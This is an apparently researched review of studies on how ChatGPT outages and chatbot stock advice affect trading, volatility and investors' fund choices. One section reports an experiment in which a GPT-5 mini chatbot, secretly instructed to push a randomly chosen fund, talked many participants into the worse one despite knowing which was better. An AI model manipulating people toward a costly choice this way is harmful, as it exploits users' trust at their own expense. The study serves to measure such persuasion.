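Investors can still trade during a ChatGPT outage, unlike Robinhood's customers when Robinhood went down, but they can't ask ChatGPT to summarise an earnings report or judge a share. If trading changes while ChatGPT is down, and nothing else about the day is unusual, the change shows how much people's use of ChatGPT was affecting the market.

Economists who study these outages mostly agree that fewer shares change hands and prices move less, but they disagree about why. Some think that well-informed investors pause their trading, and others that the outages stop a crowd of ChatGPT users from overreacting in unison.

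### How the outage design works

The researcher takes the start and end of each failure from OpenAI's public incident reports and keeps the failures that overlap with stock market hours. The next step is to estimate the counterfactual, which here means how each stock would have traded with ChatGPT working. For this the researcher uses the same stock at the same time of day on earlier days, because trading follows a daily rhythm. With five earlier days, the simplest version of the estimate is

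$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i,p}\left(Y_{i,0,p} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5} Y_{i,-d,p}\right)$$

where $Y_{i,0,p}$ is the outcome for stock $i$ in interval $p$ on the day of the outage, $Y_{i,-d,p}$ is the outcome in the same interval $d$ trading days earlier, and $M$ is the number of stock-intervals during outages. In practice a regression does this sum and also adjusts for things like the stock's recent returns.

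On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT went down at 12:41 p.m. New York time and stayed down past the market's close at 4 p.m. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) divides that afternoon into 40 five-minute intervals and compares them with the same intervals on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March. It leaves out 15 March because ChatGPT failed that day too.

An outage cuts off all ChatGPT users at once, so a study of outages can detect an effect on stock prices that a randomised trial of individual investors would miss. But no unaffected group remains for comparison that day, so the estimate also includes the effects of anything else unusual about that day.

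Outages let researchers estimate the effect of access to ChatGPT. An outage removes every answer, including tips to buy, tips to sell, summaries of company reports and help with work unrelated to shares. Researchers can't see what ChatGPT would have told anyone, so they can't estimate the effect of a particular recommendation, or a feedback coefficient. If half of its answers about a company would have led people to buy and half to sell, access could raise trading volume a lot without changing the price.

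Studying a short outage also misses influence that lasts after the conversation ends. Someone who consulted ChatGPT at breakfast can act on the answer at noon, even if ChatGPT is down by then. Users may also have learned from it. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, cites earlier research on customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down.

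### Twenty-one outages

The study by He covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024, each lasting 16 to 390 minutes of trading time, and 2,340 American stocks popular with small investors. It identifies small investors' trades by their prices. American brokers usually send these orders to wholesalers instead of an exchange, and the wholesalers fill them at a price a fraction of a cent better than the public quote.

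In an average five-minute interval, small investors made 65 trades in a stock, totaling about 7,900 shares. During outages, volume fell by about 440 shares, or 5.6 percent, and the number of trades fell by 6.3 percent. The drop in volume barely changes after excluding days with company news, or outages that coincided with major economic announcements, lasted less than half an hour or began early in the morning.

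A placebo test that dates each outage one day early is less reassuring. It finds a drop of about 190 shares, which is not statistically significant, and He concludes that the effect is unique to real outages. But 190 is more than two fifths of the 440-share drop estimated for real outages, and the placebo's 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from a drop of about 470 shares to a rise of about 90, includes that estimate. The lack of significance therefore doesn't show that the placebo effect is negligible, which is the problem equivalence testing is meant to fix.

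Stocks also moved together less during outages. One test used principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern of joint movement that accounts for the most variation in returns. Within industries, that pattern explained 20.8 percent of the variation on comparison days and 14.1 percent during outages. Across the whole market, the figures were 17.0 and 11.4 percent. A second method measures how much of each stock's movement the market or its industry can explain. It also found less joint movement during outages, but all three versions of it are significant only at the 10 percent level. For a typical stock, the share explained by the market fell from roughly 19 percent to 16 percent.

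The study's explanation is that ChatGPT is a "belief homogenizer". It gives many people similar answers, so they form similar opinions and place similar orders. The order data support this less strongly than the price data do. Small investors' *order imbalance* is their purchases minus their sales, divided by the sum of the two. Within industries, the main common pattern explained 2.5 percent of the variation in imbalances on comparison days and 1.5 percent during outages. Across the market, it explained 3.2 and 3.0 percent, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Imbalances were no less one-sided during outages and fluctuated only about 1 percent more.

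He also reports that small investors disagreed more during outages, but the measures of disagreement are indirect. Two of them subtract the turnover of the whole market from small investors' turnover in a stock. Since small investors were trading less, these measures probably rose because everyone else's trading fell further, which is little evidence of whether opinions had diverged. The third compares small investors' turnover with the amount predicted from the stock's price movements. It rose too, but calmer prices would raise it by lowering the prediction.

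Volatility within five-minute intervals fell by about 9 percent during the outages. Company-specific volatility fell by 12.1 percent, industry-wide volatility by 20.6 percent and market-wide volatility by 27.5 percent. Trading also became cheaper, with effective spreads (roughly the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it again) down by 4.4 percent. Small investors traded more strongly against recent price moves. If a stock had opened 1 percent higher, their order imbalance was lower by 0.017 during outages, compared with 0.003 normally. Investors who sell after a rise and buy after a fall make it easier for others to trade, and the study concludes that ChatGPT had been crowding them out.

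These results fit the idea that ChatGPT turns independent mistakes, which would cancel out, into shared ones. But the size of the market-wide effect is hard to believe. Small investors' trades fell by about 6 percent, and those missing trades would have had to be extraordinarily influential to account for more than a quarter of the market's volatility. Lower volatility and stocks moving together less also aren't fully separate findings. Most stocks swing when the whole market does, so anything that made the outage days calmer would produce both.

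### The reversal table

Similar trades could make prices more accurate if the shared opinion is right. The study by He therefore tested whether prices kept moving in the direction of small investors' orders, which would suggest that the orders carried information, or later reversed, which would suggest temporary price pressure. In the table below, a positive coefficient means that prices kept moving in that direction, and a negative one means that they reversed. The "change" columns show how much the coefficient differed when ChatGPT was down, and t-statistics are in brackets.

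| Time after the orders | Selling, ChatGPT working | Selling, change in outage | Buying, ChatGPT working | Buying, change in outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.009 (3.67) | −0.013 (−1.81) | 0.007 (2.68) | 0.007 (1.21) |
| 10 minutes | 0.012 (2.90) | −0.022 (−1.83) | 0.012 (2.81) | 0.002 (0.18) |
| 15 minutes | 0.010 (2.08) | −0.030 (−1.87) | 0.019 (2.97) | −0.002 (−0.13) |
| 25 minutes | 0.007 (0.94) | −0.041 (−1.68) | 0.019 (1.79) | 0.001 (0.02) |
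| 1 day | −0.092 (−1.53) | 0.544 (1.88) | 0.081 (1.14) | −0.156 (−0.73) |
| 3 days | −0.196 (−2.44) | 0.484 (1.87) | 0.160 (1.50) | −0.545 (−2.79) |
| 5 days | −0.191 (−1.99) | 0.290 (1.08) | 0.239 (1.92) | −0.284 (−1.19) |

Suppose small investors place three orders to sell a stock for every order to buy, an imbalance of −0.5. When ChatGPT is working, the price dips slightly over the next few minutes, but after three days it is about 0.1 percent higher ($-0.196 \times -0.5$, with returns in percent) because the sellers had pushed it too low. During an outage, the three-day coefficient becomes $-0.196 + 0.484 = 0.288$, so the price falls 0.14 percent after the same selling. We would expect this difference if ChatGPT had been encouraging people to sell too much.

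None of the seven changes on the sell side is significant at the usual 5 percent level, though, and at five days the change isn't significant even at 10 percent. The amounts are also small. A recovery of 0.1 percent is about the same as the average effective spread of 0.09 percent, so nobody could profit much from trading on it.

The placebo outages raise further doubts about the results at longer horizons. Pretending that ChatGPT failed a day earlier changes the three-day selling coefficient by 0.313 and the five-day one by 0.507, and the five-day change is larger than the one for the real outages. Some resemblance is natural because the return windows for the real and pretend days overlap. The test casts less doubt on the short horizons, where the placebo changes have the opposite sign to the real ones.

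The table shows the opposite pattern for purchases. When ChatGPT is working, purchases precede gains that are still growing after five days, as informed buying should. During outages, the three-day coefficient drops by 0.545, to −0.385, so purchases precede losses. Taken at face value, these results mean that access to ChatGPT improved small investors' buying. The three-day drop is the only one of the table's 14 changes that is significant at the 5 percent level, and it is also significant at the 1 percent level. The paper's text contradicts the table by reporting no significant change in buying during outages. Slides by He for a June 2026 conference repeat the number with three stars beside it.

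The strong result for purchases could be a fluke. Among 14 independent tests with no true effects, the chance of at least one result this strong is about 7 percent, and the coefficients at one and five days are much weaker. But chance could explain the results for sales even more easily, since none of those estimates is as strong. He concentrates on selling because people can sell only what they own, so a sale probably involves more thought, whereas people often buy whatever has caught their eye. That is a fair reason to expect a clearer result for sales, but it doesn't explain a strong result in the opposite direction for purchases.

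Two further tests give some support to the overreaction explanation. The first splits the selling imbalance into a part that continues earlier order flow, a part that responds to recent returns, and a remainder meant to capture behaviour such as overreaction. The three-day change in the remainder is 0.670 (t-statistic 2.79). However, the largest one-day change, 1.057, is in the part that continues earlier order flow, so the effect isn't confined to the remainder, contrary to the paper's claim. In the second test, the outage effect was clearly weaker for companies with many recent news events. The suggested reason is that ChatGPT gives more varied answers when it has more material, but the study had no access to those answers.

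The paper's abstract attributes the synchronised trading to collective overreaction more confidently than the estimates justify. The estimates are weak evidence that ChatGPT made small investors' sales worse, and one of them is stronger evidence that it made their purchases better.

### Informed traders or an excitable crowd

In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight outages of the same kind between February and August 2023 and reached a much more favourable view of ChatGPT. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the work was done, give different figures for the drop in trading volume. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts it at roughly 10 percent, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* at roughly 6 percent.

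According to Chong, trading volume fell markedly only about 30 minutes into an outage. That suggests people were using ChatGPT to digest information before deciding, since a program that needed it to place orders would have stopped trading immediately. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news, and larger among institutions than among small investors.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao also found that trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages. He found the same two things and attributed the higher levels at normal times to overreaction. Cheng, Lin and Zhao attribute them to informed trading. A dealer who suspects that a customer knows something will raise the price quickly after the customer buys, so if informed customers lose their research tool and pause, each trade moves the price less. Both explanations fit the findings. Choosing between them requires knowing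 whether the price moves that ChatGPT users cause turn out to be right, which lower volatility during an outage can't show.

In a 2024 working paper, Cheng, Lin and Zhao used the drop in each company's trading volume during ChatGPT outages to measure how much investors relied on ChatGPT for that company. They found early evidence that greater reliance was associated with more informative share prices in the long run. But these companies may differ in other ways. For example, investors may use ChatGPT most for companies that publish a lot, and those companies' share prices might have become more informative anyway. The measure of reliance must also be noisy because it is based on eight outages.

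Records of actual conversations would be better evidence. A study by Ecker and others, which He cites, had such records from a large AI provider. It found that heavier use was associated with both more informed trading and lower liquidity, and that the tone of the answers was correlated with the same day's abnormal returns. If so, overreaction isn't needed to explain the higher trading costs that He found when ChatGPT was working.

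Jiawei Wang offers a way for both sides to be right. In the model in *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, wider use of chatbots brings more information into prices but also makes traders' errors more alike, so market efficiency first rises with adoption and then falls. A much simpler calculation shows how that can happen. Let a share $a$ of investors use the same chatbot. The others miss some news, which on its own would leave the price wrong by $m$, and the chatbot makes a mistake $e$ that all its users share. If $m$ and $e$ are independent, the variance of the price error is

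$$(1-a)^2\sigma_m^2 + a^2\sigma_e^2$$

which is smallest at $a^* = \sigma_m^2/(\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2)$. Say the missed news has a standard deviation of 2 percent and the shared mistake 1 percent. With no users, the typical price error is 2 percent. With 80 percent of investors using the chatbot it reaches its minimum, 0.89 percent, and with everyone using it the error is back up to 1 percent. Universal use is still far better than none in this example, because the chatbot is better than the people it replaces.

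Wang estimates that the efficiency gains peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, around mid-October 2023. All eight outages in Cheng, Lin and Zhao's study came before then, which is consistent with timing explaining why their results differ from He's. But 14 of He's 21 outages, which account for three quarters of the total outage time, also came before then, so timing can't explain most of the disagreement. Splitting He's sample at October 2023 would be a useful test, although only seven outages would fall in the later period.

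Wang also used outages directly and found that *variance ratios* rose. A variance ratio compares the variance of returns over a long interval with the variance expected from adding up shorter intervals. It is above 1 when price moves tend to continue, as they do if the market absorbs news slowly, and below 1 when they tend to reverse. Wang interprets the rise as slower price discovery, which supports Cheng, Lin and Zhao, but that interpretation depends on the starting level. An increase from 1.0 to 1.1 would mean slower absorption of news, while an increase from 0.9 to 1.0 would mean reversals had disappeared, as He's account predicts.

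The studies may disagree partly because they cover different investors. The trades He studied all come from small investors, whereas Cheng, Lin and Zhao found a bigger response among institutions, which may use the tool more skilfully. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 percent a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk, though a later version gives 2 to 4 percent. Other kinds of funds gained nothing significant. Small investors could therefore be overreacting while hedge funds profit. But Wang finds that small investors' profits improved relative to institutional benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with both He's overreaction and the idea that professionals get most of the benefit.

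The length of the interruption also matters. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that bid-ask spreads widened in Italy during its temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, whereas spreads narrowed in He's study of outages lasting hours. Analysts based in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. During a short outage, dealers may face fewer well-informed customers and quote better prices, but over weeks the supply of analysis shrinks and everyone is less sure what a share is worth. Both effects could occur with the same technology and the same investors.

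The studies therefore agree on volume and short-run volatility, and differ mostly in how they interpret those findings. The evidence somewhat favours Cheng, Lin and Zhao's interpretation, mainly because He's direct test for overreaction is weak. The findings do conflict on whether small investors in particular trade better or worse with ChatGPT.

### Few events and odd comparison days

He's sample has 1,561,693 observations, but ChatGPT failed only 21 times, and four of those failures account for half of the outage time. When trading is light across the market one afternoon, it is light in thousands of stocks at once, so counting each stock separately adds little information. Suppose market-wide volume at a given hour typically differs from the previous week's average by 12 percent. The standard error of the average difference is then $12/\sqrt{21} = 2.6$ percentage points with 21 outages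 and 4.2 points with eight. A drop of 5.6 percent in the first case, or 10 percent in the second, is a little over two standard errors from zero. He clusters the standard errors by date to account for stocks moving together, which is why most of the t-statistics are around 2 despite the large sample.

With so few outages, a couple of unusual comparison days can affect the result. The comparison days for the 20 March 2023 outage fell in the week after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when markets were unusually nervous. The outage on the afternoon of 26 December 2024 fell in the quiet period after Christmas. One of its comparison days was 18 December, when the Federal Reserve published an interest-rate decision at 2 p.m., the time the outage window opens, and American shares closed almost 3 percent lower. In both cases, trading during the outage would look calm beside the comparison days even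 if nobody used ChatGPT to invest. He's check for economic announcements removes four outages because of announcements on the outage day, but it keeps these two.

Heavy demand might also cause outages. If people flood ChatGPT with questions when markets are busy, it will tend to fail on days with more trading than usual. That would hide a drop in volume, so it can't explain the drop that the studies found. He traced the causes of 11 outages, including software bugs and database trouble, and found none connected with the stock market. The causes also included power failures at a cloud provider's data centre, which raise a separate problem because they can take down other companies' services at the same time. Cheng, Lin and Zhao guarded against this by searching the news for simultaneous failures elsewhere.

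Even an outage confined to ChatGPT affects more than investment research. An analyst who has to write a report without it has less time to trade, so trading volume falls even though ChatGPT never gave advice about a stock. Some of the missing trades may also only be delayed. Wu found this kind of delay among programmers who write trading bots for the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number releasing new trading code fell to about two thirds of normal, then rebounded three days later. Bots that were already running kept trading throughout.

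The three-day and five-day returns need special caution. The outage on 24 May 2023 covered the last 16 minutes of trading. The three-day test relates orders placed in those minutes to the stock's return over the next 1,170 minutes of trading, when investors could generally consult ChatGPT again. This can in principle show whether the orders were well judged, but each stock has only one three-day return per outage, which the regression repeats for every five-minute interval, and any news in those three days affects that return.

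### Switching to another chatbot

During an outage, some users turn to Gemini or Claude. The estimates therefore probably understate the true effect on trading volume, since people who switch keep trading. For common movement, the direction of the error is less clear. If everyone normally asks one chatbot and an outage sends them to several that give different answers, their opinions will diverge even though nobody has stopped using AI. The outage would then measure the effect of relying on a single model rather than the effect of relying on AI at all.

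AI models can interpret the same news differently. *When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026) tested six models on the same headlines about American companies from 2023 and 2024. When the cinema chain AMC sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture, four models rated the news as good for the next day's share price, while those from OpenAI and Google rated it as bad. When ChatGPT was working, stocks with one standard deviation more disagreement among the models had returns about 0.16 percent lower over the rest of the week. During outages, this link was 67 percent weaker.

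That result comes closer than the volume studies to connecting the market with what chatbots tell people. The link between model disagreement and returns weakens when ChatGPT goes down, which shouldn't happen if disagreement is only a sign of ambiguous news that would divide human readers too. But the result concerns disagreement across six models, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one answer.

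Outages at several providers would help measure how easily users switch between them. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, by LeCompte, describes a study of such outages designed by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic. It covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March 2023 to November 2025 and separates severe failures at one provider from failures at several. If users switch easily, a failure at one provider should have little effect, and simultaneous failures should have a much larger one. The study looks at outages that coincide with company news and last past the market's close, so investors can't use the same tool to catch up on the news before the day's trading ends. It also measures abnormal returns against a portfolio of similar companies on the same day, which avoids much of the problem of unusual comparison days.

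### Do AI agents trade alike?

In a laboratory, researchers can see every answer a model gives. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment first run on 32 financial professionals, using AI models instead. Each participant receives a private, imperfect clue about whether an asset is valuable and can see how others have traded. Participants who ignore their clue to follow the crowd are herding. The AI agents followed their own clue in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The AI agents disregarded their clue because of others' trades in 0 to 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for the professionals. When the AI agents did disregard their clue, they usually traded against the crowd rather than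 herding.

Better calculation doesn't fully explain how the agents behaved. They gave too little weight to the information in other people's trades, which sometimes cost them money. They also made few sensible decisions when the experimenters reversed the usual color meanings, using red for a promising clue and green for a bad one.

Hansen and Lee's finding doesn't contradict He's claim, because it concerns a different kind of herding. They gave each agent its own clue and tested whether it would imitate others. Thousands of people who ask ChatGPT about the same headline can all trade the same way without imitating each other, because they share a source. Hansen and Lee explicitly leave that possibility aside.

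Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested it. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and recorded how much each would buy or sell. Some of the similarity between models is harmless, since any sensible trader buys a share that is clearly too cheap. So they removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and true value, and measured the correlation in what was left. If the leftover trades have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average over $N$ traders is

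$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

Only the first term vanishes as more traders join. In their data, a single model's leftover variance was 0.021, and the second term accounted for 0.010 of it, so even an unlimited number of such models would cancel only about half of the variance.

Pairs of more capable models were more correlated, whether or not the same company had made them. Capability scores and an indicator for a shared maker together accounted for 47 to 58 percent of the variation in correlation across pairs. The evidence is limited because the 21 pairs come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could affect a large part of the result.

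Ross and colleagues then put AI traders in a simulated market. As the AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the share's true value more closely. In a second version, every AI trader read false commentary that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. Much as in Wang's model, whether the AI traders' agreement helped or harmed depended on whether their shared information was right. The simulation probably exaggerates both effects, because the AI traders were shown the share's true value, which no real investor can see, and the false commentary told them directly to trade on a lower figure.

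Using a variety of models may not be enough to prevent similar trades. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families and changed only the presentation of a company announcement. Adding explanatory text to news of layoffs led agents from one family, Mistral, to trade on 74.7 percent of their opportunities, up from 14.0 percent. These agents made up a third of the traders, but their share of the orders in that round rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent.

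## The stocks that chatbots recommend

A chatbot's stock pick can move a share price only if users act on it and their orders are large relative to the company. Researchers have recorded what chatbots recommend, and an economist has matched the answers on one investment platform to what people bought next. Estimates of how much money follows AI stock picks across the market are still guesses. The evidence linking particular answers to prices is mostly correlational, because the studies of ChatGPT outages measured the effect of access to the chatbot, not the effect of naming a company.

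### Large companies in the news

In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) asked several language models for stock recommendations every day and saved the answers. They had to collect them in real time because a model asked today to pick stocks for 2023 may have seen in its training data which ones went up. The models recommended poorly diversified portfolios of large companies, tilted towards shares whose prices had been rising and were high relative to the companies' accounting value. Media attention was the main influence on the picks.

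ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports that one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings, mostly big technology companies, and kept 18 to 20 percent of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia throughout. The portfolio became more concentrated as ChatGPT managed it, and models from Anthropic, xAI and Google appeared to do the same. The companies in the portfolios received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm.

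The picks earned no statistically significant abnormal return. Carlin and colleagues compared each stock with others of similar size, book-to-market ratio and recent performance, so a portfolio of large, rising technology shares would not show an abnormal return just because all such shares did well that year. According to Altiorem's summary of *AI managed household portfolios*, the returns may have exceeded market benchmarks before this adjustment.

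That result is weak evidence on whether the picks affect prices. If chatbot users buy large technology shares in general, the comparison stocks rise too, and the subtraction removes the effect. A stock that ChatGPT recommends every day also has no event date. Any extra demand for Nvidia would have built up gradually as people started using chatbots, and an event study could not separate it from everything else that happened to Nvidia in those years.

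The answers also depend on how people ask. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested four chatbots with a simple question, a structured one and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The recommendations suffered from financial misconceptions, errors carried over from one step to another, and outdated or invented information. The chatbots could beat the market when a person guided and supervised them, though the person's input may explain part of that result.

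Chatbots may not name any companies to people who don't ask for stocks. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) covers household finance more broadly, and according to a summary by MIT Sloan, the chatbots consistently told people to put much of their money in diversified stock funds. Carlin and colleagues asked for stock portfolios. Both results can be right, and which one matters more for prices depends on what real users ask.

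### From an answer to a purchase

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses records that link investors' questions to an AI assistant, and its answers, to the investors' trades and holdings. The records come from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced the assistant, based on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) reports further results. Gupta supervised the research, so this isn't an independent account of it.

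The data contain about 70,000 question-and-answer pairs. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5 percent of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying a fund in 18 percent of its answers. When investors didn't mention a particular stock or ticker (the short code that identifies a share or fund), about 90 percent of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36 percent of the answers that contained a buy recommendation. This figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because some of those investors would have bought anyway. Someone who buys the same index fund every payday will seem to follow the assistant whenever it recommends that fund.

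Baldinger estimated the counterfactual with a staggered difference-in-differences design, which uses the differences in when investors started using the assistant. Adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta describes this as 23 percent of the average before adoption, which implies a rise from about 33 percent of new purchases to about 41 percent.

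The shift also reduced *return loss*, the expected return that investors give up by being poorly diversified. If an investor's few shares have an expected return of 7 percent a year and a diversified portfolio with the same risk has 9 percent, the return loss is 2 percentage points. Adoption reduced return loss by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points for the less diversified investors. On a portfolio of 100,000 dollars, the average improvement is worth 430 dollars a year. This is a gain in expected return, so an investor who ignored the advice and kept a large holding of Nvidia shares could still have earned more.

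### When people adopt at different times

Staggered adoption can bias the old two-way fixed effects regression because the regression compares later adopters with people who have already adopted. The figures in this invented example are the percentage of each investor's purchases that goes to index funds, and the assistant's influence grows with use.

| Investor | Before | First quarter | Second quarter |
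|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who adopts in the first quarter | 30 | 34 | 42 |
| Ben, who adopts in the second quarter | 30 | 30 | 34 |

Comparing Ann with Ben in the first quarter gives the right answer, $(34-30)-(30-30) = 4$ points. But the regression also compares Ben with Ann in the second quarter, when Ben adopts and Ann already has, which gives $(34-30)-(42-34) = -4$ points even though the assistant raised both investors' purchases of index funds. The regression averages the two comparisons, so its estimate can be near zero.

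The newer methods drop the second comparison. Callaway and Sant'Anna's 2021 estimator compares each group of adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet or never do, and then averages the results. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a study of investment funds around the releases of new language models, uses this estimator to avoid the bias.

Baldinger's abstract calls the design staggered difference-in-differences, which could mean the old regression or one of its replacements. The old regression's bias comes from effects that grow or shrink after adoption. If Ann's share had jumped to 34 percent and stayed there, the second comparison would also have given 4 points. Gupta reports that the shift towards funds appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later, with no difference in trends before adoption. If the shift stayed roughly the same size over those months,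 even the old regression would give a reasonable estimate.

A more serious worry is that whatever leads people to adopt the assistant may also change what they buy. An investor who decides in March to plan seriously for retirement might start using the assistant and buying index funds that same month. Flat trends before March wouldn't reveal this, and no choice of estimator would fix it.

Baldinger found a natural experiment. In December 2025 the platform rewrote its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every question, to encourage recommendations of specific tickers. It reversed the change in January 2026. The share of answers that told people to buy a specific ticker rose from 18 to 33 percent under the new prompt, then fell to 6 percent after the reversal. The share of purchases going to funds rose by 8 points under the new prompt and fell by 8 points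 afterwards. Investors didn't choose the timing of these changes, so a personal decision to diversify can't easily explain both the rise and the fall in fund purchases.

The changes weren't proportional, though. Fund purchases rose by 8 points when the recommendation rate rose by 15, but fell by only 8 when the rate fell by 27. A proportional fall in purchases would have been about 14 points. Perhaps people kept following advice they had received in December. The timing also makes the changes harder to interpret, because many investors rebalance their portfolios or sell losing shares for tax reasons around the new year. Investors on the same platform who didn't use the assistant would make a good comparison group for those two months.

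Together, the two designs provide good evidence that this assistant changed what people bought. It is less clear how far this applies to an ordinary chatbot, because Mezzi's users had connected their accounts to the platform, so the assistant could refer to shares they owned when explaining its advice. Gupta reports that investors were more likely to follow answers that drew on their holdings, while other personal details made no detectable difference.

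### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

The assistant on Baldinger's platform mostly gave advice that finance professors would approve of. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested whether people also follow a chatbot that gives bad advice. In an online experiment in April and May 2026, they asked participants to choose between two index funds that tracked the same invented index and differed only in fees.

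Each participant first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. One fund then charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent. A participant who invested $x$ units each period would end up with a sum proportional to

$$(x - \text{purchase fee}) \times (1 - \text{final fee})$$

With 50 units, the first fund gives $48 \times 0.91 = 43.68$ and the second $44 \times 0.97 = 42.68$, so the first is better however the index performs. With 100 units, the second gives 91.18 and the first 89.18. The second fund is better above about 67 units. Every participant therefore had one correct answer, which didn't depend on luck or on how much risk they liked.

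The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and was instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. The investors didn't know about this instruction. In another version, the chatbot was presented as belonging to the investor's bank, and investors learned that the bank's bonus would depend on which fund they chose, but not which fund would earn it. A third group took advice from another participant, who earned a commission for selling one of the funds. The table gives the percentage of investors who chose correctly.

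| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2 | 34.4 |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0 | 35.2 |
| Another participant | 80.1 | 48.8 |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of investors chose correctly. The neutral chatbot promoting the worse fund cut correct choices by 29.3 percentage points, so it misled at least 46 percent of the people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. The chatbot promoting the better fund corrected the choice of at least 65 percent of those who would have chosen wrongly. Warning investors about the bank's interest made no significant difference. When the researchers asked the model neutrally, it identified the better fund in 99 percent of test cases, so the bad advice didn't come from an error about the fees.

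Random assignment makes this experiment cleaner evidence of influence than any trading record, but little money was at stake. At the experiment's exchange rate and average index growth, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor about 3 pence at 50 units per period and 6 pence at 100. Few people would check a chatbot's arithmetic to save so little. The investors also had to send the chatbot at least one message, so the experiment shows what happens once people ask for advice but doesn't measure how many would ask.

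A chatbot persuaded people in both directions, which is worrying for share prices. When people buy a stock after a chatbot recommends it, their buying is therefore not evidence that the advice was right.

### How much money it takes to move a price

Choukhmane and colleagues cite industry surveys in which over half of adults in the United States and Britain have used language models for personal financial guidance. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* reports a similar share, 55 percent, in a survey of 1,000 adults, with an average investment of about 2,350 pounds per user. Across roughly 55 million British adults, that would be about 70 billion pounds. This total doesn't measure how much investment chatbots caused, because many of these people would have invested anyway and few will have put everything into a company that the chatbot named.

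Chatbots may also draw new money into shares. *The Double-Edged Mind*, an online experiment with 374 people, found that access to a chatbot made participants more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. A chatbot with 10 million users recommends one company, 1 percent of the users follow the advice, and each of them buys 500 dollars of shares. The total is

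$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 500 = 50 \text{ million dollars}$$

These users have bought 0.0025 percent of the company if it is worth 2 trillion dollars, or 10 percent if it is worth 500 million dollars.

Economists summarise how prices respond to such purchases with a *price multiplier* $M$, the percentage by which the price rises when investors buy 1 percent of the company:

$$\text{price change} = M \times \frac{\text{purchases}}{\text{market value}}$$

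When a company joins a stock index, index funds have to buy its shares even if nothing about the company has changed. Studies of such events tend to find an $M$ of around 1 for a single company, though the estimates vary widely. At $M = 1$, the giant company's share price rises by 0.0025 percent, or a quarter of a cent on a 100-dollar share, and the small company's rises by 10 percent.

The multiplier is larger for the stock market as a whole, because investors can easily swap one company's shares for another's but have no close substitute for shares in general. Gabaix and Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar people move into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. That figure would apply if chatbots persuaded people to move money from the bank into index funds, but not if users sold one company's shares to buy another's.

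No event study could detect the effect on the giant company, because with daily noise of 2.5 percentage points, as in the earlier example of stock tips, the effect would reach two standard errors only after about four million independent recommendations. The effect on the small company would be four times the daily noise, so a single recommendation would be enough to detect it. If 1 percent of the small company's shares change hands on a normal day, 50 million dollars is ten days' worth of trading, so the price would probably jump before many of the users had finished buying.

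When asked for stocks, chatbots mostly name very large companies, so a typical recommendation probably has a negligible effect on the stock's price. Even if repeated recommendations brought in another 50 million dollars every month for a year, the users would own only 0.03 percent of the giant company. The risk comes from the occasional small company that a chatbot suddenly recommends to many people. This fits Barber and colleagues' finding that herding on Robinhood preceded detectable losses only in smaller companies.

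Advice to buy index funds also concentrates money, but less dangerously. On Baldinger's platform, 54 percent of the recommendations were for one Vanguard fund, VTI, which holds only 16 percent of the assets in its category. VTI tracks the whole American stock market, so money put into it is spread across thousands of companies in proportion to their size. Any visible price effect would more likely be on the individual shares that investors sold, or stopped buying, to pay for the fund.

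### Answers and returns on the same day

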